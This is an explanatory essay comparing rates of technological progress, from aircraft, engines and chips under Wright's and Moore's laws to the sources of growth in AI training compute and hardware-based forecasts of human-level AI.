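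### Did transport keep improving at the same rate?

The aircraft series has one of the best fits in the collection, but it ends in 1975. The US Office of Technology Assessment's figures for the Douglas DC-3 of 1936 and the Boeing 747 of 1970 imply almost the same rate, 12.1% a year. The product of seats and speed doubled six times over those 34 years, with extra seats accounting for 4.3 of the doublings and extra speed for 1.7.

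Neither trend continued. The Airbus A380, which entered service in 2007, typically had about 525 seats and flew about as fast as the 747. That is an improvement of 0.7% a year since 1970. If the earlier rate had continued, an aircraft flying at the same speed in 2007 would have needed about 37,000 seats.

The group's method cannot easily detect such a plateau. Triulzi and Magee explain that the fitted lines use only record-breaking values. A technology that stops improving sets no more records, so the years of stagnation add no points to the graph and do not lower the fitted rate.

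Woo and Magee's figures for piston engines show that improvement slowed over time. Power per dollar rose by 12.7% a year between 1896 and 1925, but by only 7.1% a year over the whole period to 1971. The rate after 1925 must therefore have been around 3.6%, at which power per dollar doubles in 19 years instead of five or six. Electric motors slowed as well, from 5.5% a year up to 1929 to 2.9% over the full period to 1993. Processor chips kept nearly the same rate, at 38% a year for 1972–85 and 36% for 1972–2006.

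Woo and Magee looked for such slowdowns in the technologies behind 18 products and found no consistent pattern. They compared the rate of improvement up to the year when 10% of potential buyers owned the product with the rate up to the year when 50% did. The rate was lower over the longer period for ten products and higher for eight, about what chance would produce. But both periods began in the same year, so the longer one included all of the shorter one, which would hide much of any slowdown.

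Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, doubt that S-curves describe technologies over the long term. They argue that a component or a company's product may level off while the technology as a whole continues to improve. They cite one type of lithography equipment used in chip making, whose performance flattened and then rose again. AI Impacts, however, found 18 plateaus in 11 series, between periods of progress that lasted 20 years on average. It was looking for examples of progress stopping, so its list cannot show how common plateaus are. But the list does show that an exponential trend that fits well for a few decades may not continue for the next few.

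### Comparing like with like

People usually compare the number of transistors on a chip with the speed of a vehicle. But speed is part of the service a vehicle provides, while a transistor is a component, and nobody buys a computer for the transistors themselves. A closer comparison would match transistor count with a property of a car's engine, or a vehicle's speed with how fast a computer works.

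In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the unit costs of 66 technologies, including transistors and American cars. The table combines their rates with those of the Magee group and figures from earlier sections.

| Basis of comparison | Computing | Transport | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Transistors per chip, 36% | Engine power per kilogram, 5.7% | 6 |
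| Unit cost | Transistor, 50% | American car, 8% | 6 |
| Capacity | Calculations per second, 33% | Passengers × speed of aircraft, 12% | 3 |
| Service per dollar | Calculations, 47% (1945–2006) | Air cargo, 5.5%; rail freight, 1.9% | 9 to 25 |
| Speed while it was rising | Clock frequency, 32% (1975–2000) | Airspeed record, 5.4% (1913–65) | 6 |
| Speed since | Almost none since 2004 | Almost none since 1976 | |

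Until clock speeds stalled, computing improved faster than transport on every measure compared, usually about six times as fast. But the contrast between exponential growth and a plateau depends on comparing a measure of chips that kept rising with a measure of vehicles that stopped rising. Clock frequency and airspeed both rose exponentially for decades and then levelled off.

Over fifty years, a sixfold difference in rates is still the difference between growing 66-million-fold, at 36% a year, and growing 20-fold, at 6%.

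Even a matched comparison is imperfect, because products change. Farmer and Lafond say that finding a fixed unit is a problem throughout technological forecasting. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is a good unit, but power stations have become cleaner and safer, which added to their costs. A television set is a bad unit because modern sets do far more than old ones. Car buyers now also pay for airbags, air conditioning and a longer-lasting engine, so the price per car understates the improvement.

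Estimated rates of improvement also depend on the period measured. Triulzi and Magee put the growth of wireless data rates at 50% a year from 1970, while Woo and Magee put it at 26% a year from 1946. Small differences between technologies therefore mean little, but the gap between chips and engines is too large to be explained by the choice of dates.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. He found that the cost of each aircraft fell as the factory completed more of them:

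c = c1·x^(−w)

Here c1 is the cost of the first aircraft, x is the total number built so far, and w is a constant. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling reduces the cost by 20%.

Wright studied aircraft of a fixed design. Basnet and Magee (2016) explain in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* that he attributed the savings to workers' growing experience, better use of materials and better tools. Others later applied his formula, now called Wright's law, to whole industries whose designs kept changing. The cost of the Ford Model T also followed it quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

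Moore's law, in its general form, relates cost to time instead of production. In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that the two laws are equivalent if production grows exponentially. Suppose that cost falls at rate k and cumulative production grows at rate g:

c = c0·exp(−k·t)

x = x0·exp(g·t)

The second equation gives t = ln(x/x0)/g. Substituting this into the first gives

c = c0·(x/x0)^(−k/g)

This is Wright's law with w = k/g. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year while production doubled roughly every three years, so g is 0.23 and w is 0.43. Their cost fell by 26% with each doubling of production.

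The formula can be rearranged as k = w·g, which gives one reason why chips improved so quickly. In Moore's figures for the 35 years to 2003, the number of transistors shipped each year grew about 300-million-fold and their average price fell 3.75-million-fold. That makes w about 0.78, meaning each doubling of output came with a 42% fall in price, and g about 0.56, meaning output doubled every 15 months. Chips therefore had both a larger price fall per doubling and more doublings than solar panels.

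Car makers could never have matched that growth in output. They built about 28 million vehicles in 1968, so a 300-million-fold increase would have meant more than a million new vehicles a year for every person on Earth. People can own billions of transistors because each one takes up almost no room.

The formula does not show that higher production caused the lower prices. Moore's two growth figures also give the earlier estimate of demand elasticity, 1.29, which is 1 divided by 0.78. That estimate assumes that lower prices raised sales, while the formula assumes that higher sales lowered prices. Both effects probably occurred, and the two figures cannot show how much each contributed.

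The difference matters to governments because subsidising solar panels to speed up the growth of production should make costs fall faster under Wright's law but not under Moore's. The Second World War provides a better test than most, because governments ordered weapons for military reasons and not because they had become cheap. Singh and colleagues cite a study of military products from the war by François Lafond and others, who found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

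Magee and colleagues favour Moore's law when a data series covers many different designs, and Wright's law when it covers a single design in one factory. They also measured effort by the number of patents. In some fields performance grew exponentially even though patents did not, which is hard to explain if progress depends directly on effort.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws on 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

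The researchers tested six formulas. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A third formula, which relates cost to each year's production instead of total production to date, did slightly worse over short periods. Economies of scale may therefore explain a good part of what people usually credit to experience. A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

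The two leading laws performed alike because, as in Sahal's explanation, production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. The measured values of w clustered tightly around k/g. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. The 2013 database had too few technologies with irregular production to show which law is right when they disagree.

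Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The expected ranges were wide: 3 to 12 cents for 2020 and 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond worked out how such errors grow. In their basic model, the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by a constant trend μ and a random shock n:

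y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

A shock in this model has a permanent effect, because the next year's change starts from wherever the last one left the cost. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

Forecast errors come from shocks that accumulate after the forecast and from an imperfect estimate of the trend. The error from the trend estimate grows faster because the same mistake repeats every year. With five years of data, a forecast 20 years ahead has a typical error about nine times as large as a forecast one year ahead.

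Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with time much as they expected, but were larger than the basic model allowed. To match them, they had to assume that good and bad years tend to come in runs. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress also appeared a little slower than predicted.

Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The typical yearly shock was 24% for transistors and 5% for American cars. In the basic model, a forecaster with all the data would expect transistors to become about 150 times cheaper in ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 2.4, and cars to become 2.2 times cheaper, with a typical error of a factor of 1.2.

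The paper's forecast for solar panels started from a price of 82 cents per watt in 2013 and implied about 27 cents for 2024. Panels sold for around 10 cents that year, which was within the forecast's 95% range but near the bottom.

### Parts that have to change together

Those tests show that improvement is often steady, but not why its rate varies so much between technologies. One explanation is that designers can improve some products one part at a time, while in others a change to one part forces changes to several more. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney et al., 2009) models this idea.

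In the simplest version, every part of a product affects d parts, including itself. A designer picks a part at random and redesigns it, which gives all d parts it affects new random costs. The designer keeps the change only if those parts now cost less in total.

Improvements become harder to find as the product gets better, because fewer random changes beat what the designer already has. If C is the current cost as a fraction of the original, the chance that d new costs add up to less than the old ones is proportional to C^d. The saving from a successful change is proportional to C. The average fall in cost per attempt is therefore

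B·C^(d+1)

where B is a constant. After many attempts, m, the cost is roughly proportional to m^(−1/d). If attempts increase in line with production, this is Wright's law with w = 1/d. The full version also includes γ, the difficulty of improving each part on its own, and gives w = 1/(d·γ) when every part affects the same number of others.

To halve the cost, designers need 2^d times as many attempts as they have made so far. That is twice as many if d is 1, eight times as many if d is 3 and 64 times as many if d is 6.

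The parts of a car affect one another, so a more powerful engine needs a stronger gearbox, more cooling and better brakes. These add weight, which uses up some of the extra power and may require stiffer suspension. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent modules than chips that process information. Designers often have to give one part several jobs to keep such a machine reasonably small, and they spend much of their effort on side effects such as waste heat.

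A logic gate outputs a 0 or a 1, and the next gate needs only that value to work. Designers can therefore improve one circuit without redesigning its neighbours, and can copy a better transistor billions of times. This independence is limited because all the transistors on a chip share its wiring and cooling. After Dennard scaling ended, designers could no longer raise the clock speed without overheating the whole chip.

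Making chips is much less modular than designing them, which is partly why the industry needed a roadmap to coordinate its suppliers. Anyone applying the model has to decide whether d describes the chip or the factory, and the two choices could give very different answers.

### What changes when the size changes

Basnet and Magee added a second explanation, which is how strongly performance responds to a change in the design. They combined it with McNerney's in one formula:

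k = K·A/d

K is the yearly growth rate of a pool of inventive ideas that engineers in every field can use. Inventors combine old ideas into new ones, so the pool grows exponentially as long as they make more attempts each year. A is the scaling exponent. If performance is proportional to a dimension s raised to the power A, then a 1% change in s changes performance by about A%.

Halving the width of a transistor roughly doubles its speed and fits four times as many into the same area, so a chip's calculations per second rise eightfold and A is 3. Combustion engines benefit from getting larger instead. A larger engine produces somewhat more power per unit of volume, because its cylinders produce power in proportion to their volume but lose heat through their surface. Basnet and Magee put A at 1 or less for engines.

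Scaling alone would therefore make chips improve about three times as fast as engines. The measured rates are 36% and 5.7%, a ratio of just over six. The model can account for the rest of the difference if parts interact about twice as much in an engine as in a chip, which is plausible. Basnet and Magee report that a separate test, using patent data from a range of fields, supported the predicted effect of interactions, but they give no values of d for engines or chips. They also derived A = 3 for calculations per second, whereas the 36% is for transistors per chip, which depend only on the square of the shrinkage. With A = 2, interactions would have to explain a factor of three. They acknowledge that two technologies are not a rigorous test and suggest measuring A in at least ten.

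The same reasoning helps to explain why better engines did so little for speed. Because of drag, a vehicle's top speed rises only with the cube root of its power. If engines of a given weight become 5.7% more powerful each year, top speed rises only 1.9% a year and takes 36 years to double. Chips, by contrast, improved proportionally more than their transistors shrank.

Basnet and Magee conclude that rates differ at least partly for such technical reasons, and not mainly because some industries spend more on research. They cite earlier work that found no correlation between a field's rate of improvement and its number of patents. Research spending still matters, because the common pool of ideas keeps growing exponentially only if inventors' efforts keep growing too. This agrees with the finding by Bloom and colleagues that each successive doubling of chip density took more researchers.

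If A and d are fixed, the improvement rate also never changes, so the formula alone cannot predict a plateau. The simulated pool of ideas can stagnate, though. Ten basic ideas allow only 1,023 combinations if each combination uses an idea at most once. When inventors have tried them all, progress stops until science supplies a new basic idea. This produces an S-curve, and a long delay before the next idea would look like a plateau.

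### Smil's objection

In "Moore's Curse", an IEEE Spectrum article warning about false hopes, Vaclav Smil concluded that progress outside microchips is slower by an order of magnitude. He cited American maize yields, which have risen by 2% a year since 1950, and the efficiency of steam turbines, which rose by 1.5% a year during the twentieth century. Indoor lighting became 2.6% more efficient each year between 1881 and 2014, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010.

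Farmer and Lafond's data mostly support Smil. Of the 53 technologies in their final sample, 48 became cheaper by 12% a year or less. The five exceptions were transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing, and the first three are computer hardware. The median decline for the whole sample was about 7% a year, higher than most of Smil's figures, partly because Smil mainly chose measures of efficiency, which have physical ceilings, while Farmer and Lafond used costs.

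Bill Gates, like Smil, complained that exponential improvement is rare and that information technology has spoiled people. Nagy and colleagues quote Gates and disagree, because they found roughly exponential improvement in products ranging from beer to gas pipelines. The disagreement is partly about whether "exponential" means improving at a constant percentage rate or improving very fast, since a steady 2% a year fits the first meaning but would still disappoint someone expecting progress as fast as the microchip's.

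Other technologies may improve faster by using chips. Benson and colleagues point to telecommunications, which improved by 14% a year when it relied on wires and by 50% a year after it went wireless and digital. The two rates are based on different measures, so the size of the increase is uncertain. They suggest that autonomous vehicles could bring a similar change to freight, but their estimate for autonomous trucks is only 4.9% a year, because these trucks still need fuel, tyres and maintenance.

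### The technologies missing from the data

All these studies depend on which technologies have long records. "History is written only about the victors," the economist William Nordhaus said in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*. A product that fails in the market leaves no thirty-year series of prices to analyse.

Some of the selection was deliberate. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable for a study of technologies that improve, but it required knowing how each series ended, which a forecaster in the past would not have known. Nuclear power was once a promising young technology, but its cost in the United States rose two- or threefold.

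The remaining sample is also uneven, because most of its 53 technologies are chemicals. Much of the data on these chemicals comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, the year before oil prices soared. Many of the chemicals are made from oil, so a longer record would probably show slower progress.

Across the 30 measured fields, improvement is faster where patents are more central in the network of citations. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to estimate rates for technologies without performance records. Their estimates cover 1,757 fields, which together include 97% of American patents, and range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 229% for some network software.

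The patent-based estimates cover more fields but are less accurate. Triulzi and Magee list them beside the measured rates where those exist. The estimate for processor chips is 44%, fairly close to the measured 36%. But for combustion engines it is 12% instead of 5.7%, for aircraft 5.9% instead of 12%, and for electronic computers 102% instead of 33%. The estimates imply that engines improve twice as fast as aircraft, when the measured rates are the other way round. Patent data also can't be used to predict which inventions will find buyers, so Nordhaus's warning about very young technologies still applies.

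## How much of AI's progress comes from better chips?

Better chips account for roughly a quarter to a third of the growth in the computation used to train leading AI models. Developers got most of the rest by buying more chips and running them for longer. They have also found ways to train models with less computation, and when those improvements are counted, the chips' share falls below a fifth.

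An AI language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training as they process text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That means it has doubled every 5.2 months, compared with about every two years for transistor counts.

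### Splitting up the growth

The training compute of a model is roughly

C = S·p·T

Here S is the cost of the chips, p is their price-performance in operations per second per dollar, and T is the length of the training run in seconds. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its own logarithm divided by the total. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, for example, better chips supply

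ln 1.4 / ln 4.5 = 0.34 / 1.50 = 22%

Newer estimates of both rates are slightly higher. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Training runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. That leaves a factor of 5 / (1.49 × 1.4), or about 2.4, for spending on chips.

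The last two columns of the table add algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of its growth vary widely, so the table uses two.

| Factor | Growth per year | k | Share of growth in training compute | Share if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Share if algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
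| Spending on chips | 2.4× | 0.87 | 54% | 32% | 22% |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 0.40 | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | 0.34 | 21% | 12% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× or 10× | 1.10 or 2.30 | | 41% | 59% |

The spending figure is what remains after subtracting the others, so it includes any change in how efficiently developers use their chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also concluded that the use of more chips was probably the main cause of growth in training compute since 2018. The figure for run length is less certain, because the analysis that gives 1.4 also attributes about a third of compute growth to longer runs, which would require runs to lengthen about 1.7-fold a year.

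The share for chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for the yearly growth of training compute is a factor of 4 to 6, and the range for price-performance is 36 to 66%. Combining the extremes gives chips a share of 17 to 37%.

The two rates also count computation differently. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that training compute counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The price-performance estimate multiplies each operation by its number of bits. If a chip switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and does twice as many operations, training compute doubles but price-performance stays the same. Epoch AI notes that major AI developers now widely use 8-bit numbers in training. If the switch doubled operations over the six years since 2020, it added 12% a year, and including that gain raises the chips' share to 32%.

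The result is similar for whole machines. The performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months, according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar therefore improved by about 33% a year and accounted for 31% of the growth in performance.

### Money in 2023, chips in 2025

The relative contributions of spending and better chips have varied greatly from year to year. The table uses Epoch's estimates of quarterly spending on 24 types of AI chip, in 2025 dollars.

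| Period | Quarterly spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | $3.8 billion to $15.5 billion (4.1×) | 0.98× | 4.0× | None |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | $39 billion to $60 billion (1.6×) | 1.8× | 2.8× | 57% |

In 2023 buyers spent most of the extra money on one product, Nvidia's H100, whose price hardly changed. In 2025 they switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Price-performance also depends on what the seller charges, so a price cut by Nvidia would improve it even if the chips stayed the same. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google gets it at close to the cost of production, while Nvidia's customers pay a large profit margin.

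Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention signs of a further slowdown in *The Epoch Brief*, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Price-performance is growing 1.49-fold a year, so better chips account for about 44% of the 2.5-fold growth. This share is larger than for training compute because total spending on chips is growing more slowly than spending on the largest training runs.

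The largest training runs cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips indefinitely. Until now, a few developers have kept them growing by raising huge sums. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. This spending covers running the models as well as training them. Epoch AI argues that scaling can continue only if the world builds computing capacity faster, although capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

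Training compute may already be growing more slowly. The highest estimate in a chart by Our World in Data is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. xAI's Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, used about 5 × 10²⁶, so the record rose only 1.9-fold in that time. But about half of the notable models in the data have no estimate, including many of the newest, so the chart may be missing a larger training run.

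If spending and the length of training runs both stopped growing, training compute would grow only because chips improved. It would then double every 1.7 years, close to the pace of Moore's law.

### Doing more with less computation

In 2020, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that training an image classifier to the standard of 2012 took 44 times less computation than it had seven years earlier. That is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Estimates for language models are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them:

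- Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025), whose authors include Neil Thompson of MIT, put it at about threefold.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates measure different things. *The Price of Progress* started from what customers pay to run a model, which can fall without the model becoming cheaper to train. It used only open models, which any company can host, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices.

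Other estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the AI safety institute MIRI, is based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two months. The figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels. It also describes catching up with an ability that some model already has, which is easier than reaching it first, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one.

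Epoch AI considers an algorithmic gain of several-fold a year likely and tenfold possible, but warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Much of what is called algorithmic gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

Better algorithms also depend partly on better hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates methods that help at any scale from those that help only in large training runs. For a small run of 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every eight. Nearly all of that gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the basis of current language models. A team at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, likewise found that the largest advances of the past took a lot of computation to develop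 and test. The table's 15% for chips therefore probably understates how much progress would slow if chips stopped improving, since researchers would also find fewer new methods.

Fast progress in algorithms limits how long a training run should last. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has to commit to its chips and methods when the run begins. If chips and methods together improve at rate k, starting T years before the deadline gives an amount of useful computation proportional to

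T·exp(−k·T)

This is greatest when T = 1/k. With price-performance rising 49% a year and algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, k is 1.5 and the best length for a run is eight months. That is only a rough guide because developers can change some things during a run, but Epoch also thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips even faster.

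### Why AI chips improved faster than transistor counts

Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much, according to Epoch. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance. That is growth of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the average since 2023. The number of transistors rose only about 14-fold, from 15 billion to 208 billion, so each transistor delivers about 15 times as much performance.

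Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained where such gains come from in a talk at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. He divided a 1,000-fold increase in the performance of single Nvidia chips over about ten years into four factors:

| Source of gain | Factor | Doublings | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 4.0 | Only a few more halvings |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 3.6 | Mostly used up |
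| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 1.0 | Only if models contain more zeros |
| Finer manufacturing | 2.5 | 1.3 | Yes, but slowly |

Finer manufacturing accounted for only 13% of the doublings. Lower precision helped most because the area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes the circuit about 16 times smaller, so many more fit in the same space. Precision can be halved only three more times, from 8 bits to 1, and chips such as the GB300 already use 4 bits. New formats have also taken three or four years to spread, because developers have to learn how to train accurate models with them.

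Specialised circuits save energy by reducing work that does not contribute to the answer. A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy to fetch and decode each instruction and move the data, rather than on the multiplication itself. One instruction to Nvidia's Tensor Cores starts dozens or hundreds of multiplications, which share that overhead. Once the overhead has fallen to 20% of the energy used, removing all of it would improve efficiency by only another 25%.

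Memory matters most when people use a model, a stage called inference. To produce each token, a word or part of a word, the chip must read the model's weights from memory. A model with 100 billion 8-bit weights takes up 100 gigabytes. If the memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes per second, a single user can receive at most 80 tokens per second, however fast the chip can multiply. When the chip serves many users at once, it can use each read of the weights to produce tokens for all of them, but each user's conversation also takes up memory.

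*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips using an index that covers their memory and the connections between them as well as their arithmetic. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Each unit of computing power thus became about 1.8 times as useful for this work. Manufacturers can repeat this gain by adding more memory and dies, as long as customers will pay for the extra silicon.

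### From computation to ability

A model trained with five times as much computation is not five times as capable. Chess is a good example because it has an old and widely used measure of ability, the Elo rating. Belle, a chess computer built at Bell Labs, examined about 160,000 positions per second and earned a rating of about 2,250 in 1983. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800, so the result implies a rating of about 2,850 for Deep Blue, though six games are too few to rate a player reliably.

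Speed doubled 10.3 times between the two machines and the rating rose by 600 points, or about 58 points per doubling. If that relationship holds steadily,

R = a + b·log2(C)

where R is the rating, C is the computing speed, b is 58 and a is a constant. When C grows exponentially, its logarithm grows by the same amount each year, and so does the rating. From Belle to Deep Blue it rose by an average of 43 points a year. Some of the rise came from better software. Today's programs need far less computation than Deep Blue to play much better chess.

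Whether this progress counts as exponential depends on the scale. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to win 10^(d/400) points for every point lost. Deep Blue's 600-point lead over Belle gives a ratio of 32 to 1. The rating rose linearly, but the expected ratio against Belle rose exponentially from 1 to 1, by about 28% a year. The expected share of points rose from 50% to 97% and can never pass 100%, so on that scale the same progress follows an S-curve.

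In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found a similar pattern in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Steady improvement in all five took exponentially more computation. Language models also show diminishing returns. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a model's error in predicting text was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Ten times as much computation reduced the error by 11%. Even a small reduction in error, however, can enable a model to succeed at a task it would otherwise fail.

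Most AI benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly, so scores flatten near 100% even if models keep improving. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index that has no such ceiling. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154. The 20-point difference is meaningful, but it can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

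According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with no matching acceleration. Forecasters therefore cannot judge a model's ability from its training compute alone.

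"Exponential" has a clearer meaning when it describes the price of a fixed ability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. By their comparison, a new car's price would drop at that rate from $50,000 to $296 in two years. On a test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from 30 cents per question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. Better chips explain about 16% of a 13-fold annual fall, or 25% of a fivefold one.

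The price of a new level of ability falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so even this trend is not a pure exponential. The decline may slow because the first company to reach that level can charge a premium for a while. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices may have fallen faster than costs. Price data alone cannot settle this reasonable concern.

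### Using hardware as a clock

For decades, forecasters have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation the brain performs and extending the trend in computing until machines match it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon, estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

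Ten years later, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He reasoned that a computer needed about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina, and that the brain was about 100,000 times as large as the retina. He expected cheap machines with that power in the 2020s.

The hardware arrived on time or early. In 2017 a $700 graphics card could perform about 10¹³ operations per second, 13 years ahead of the 1988 forecast. By Epoch's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second by about the start of 2025, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ by the end of that year. But nobody could run a human-level mind on a personal computer in 2017, so the hardware alone was not enough.

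The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2019. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of that, and at 49% growth a year, a $1,000 computer would not match it until about 2037. Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half plainly false. One of Kurzweil's predictions about ability has done better. He expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations, although Kurzweil had a much longer test in mind.

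Moravec and Kurzweil measured progress by the computing power an individual could buy for $1,000. AI developers spent billions of dollars on data centres and shared them among millions of users, so the growth in spending mattered more than the price of a personal computer. Moravec and Kurzweil also estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but training was often the largest expense for developers.

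Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation would be needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and when someone could afford it. Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹. She weighted the anchors by plausibility to get a median date of about 2050.

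Cotra's model had the same factors as the decomposition above. In the table, spending covers both more chips and longer runs, since both make a run cost more. Her spending rate applies from 2025, while the recent estimates mostly cover earlier years.

| Factor | Cotra's assumption | Growth per year | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.3× | 1.49× |
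| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 2 years | 1.4× | 3.4× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2 to 3 years | 1.3× | 3× or more |
| All three | | 2.5× | 15× or more |

Cotra's forecast was most accurate for hardware, the factor with the longest record. On a logarithmic scale, the factors together have grown about three times as fast as she assumed. In 2022 she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough to bring it about. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander concluded that much of her report had held up, including its emphasis on computation, but that it had badly underestimated progress in algorithms.

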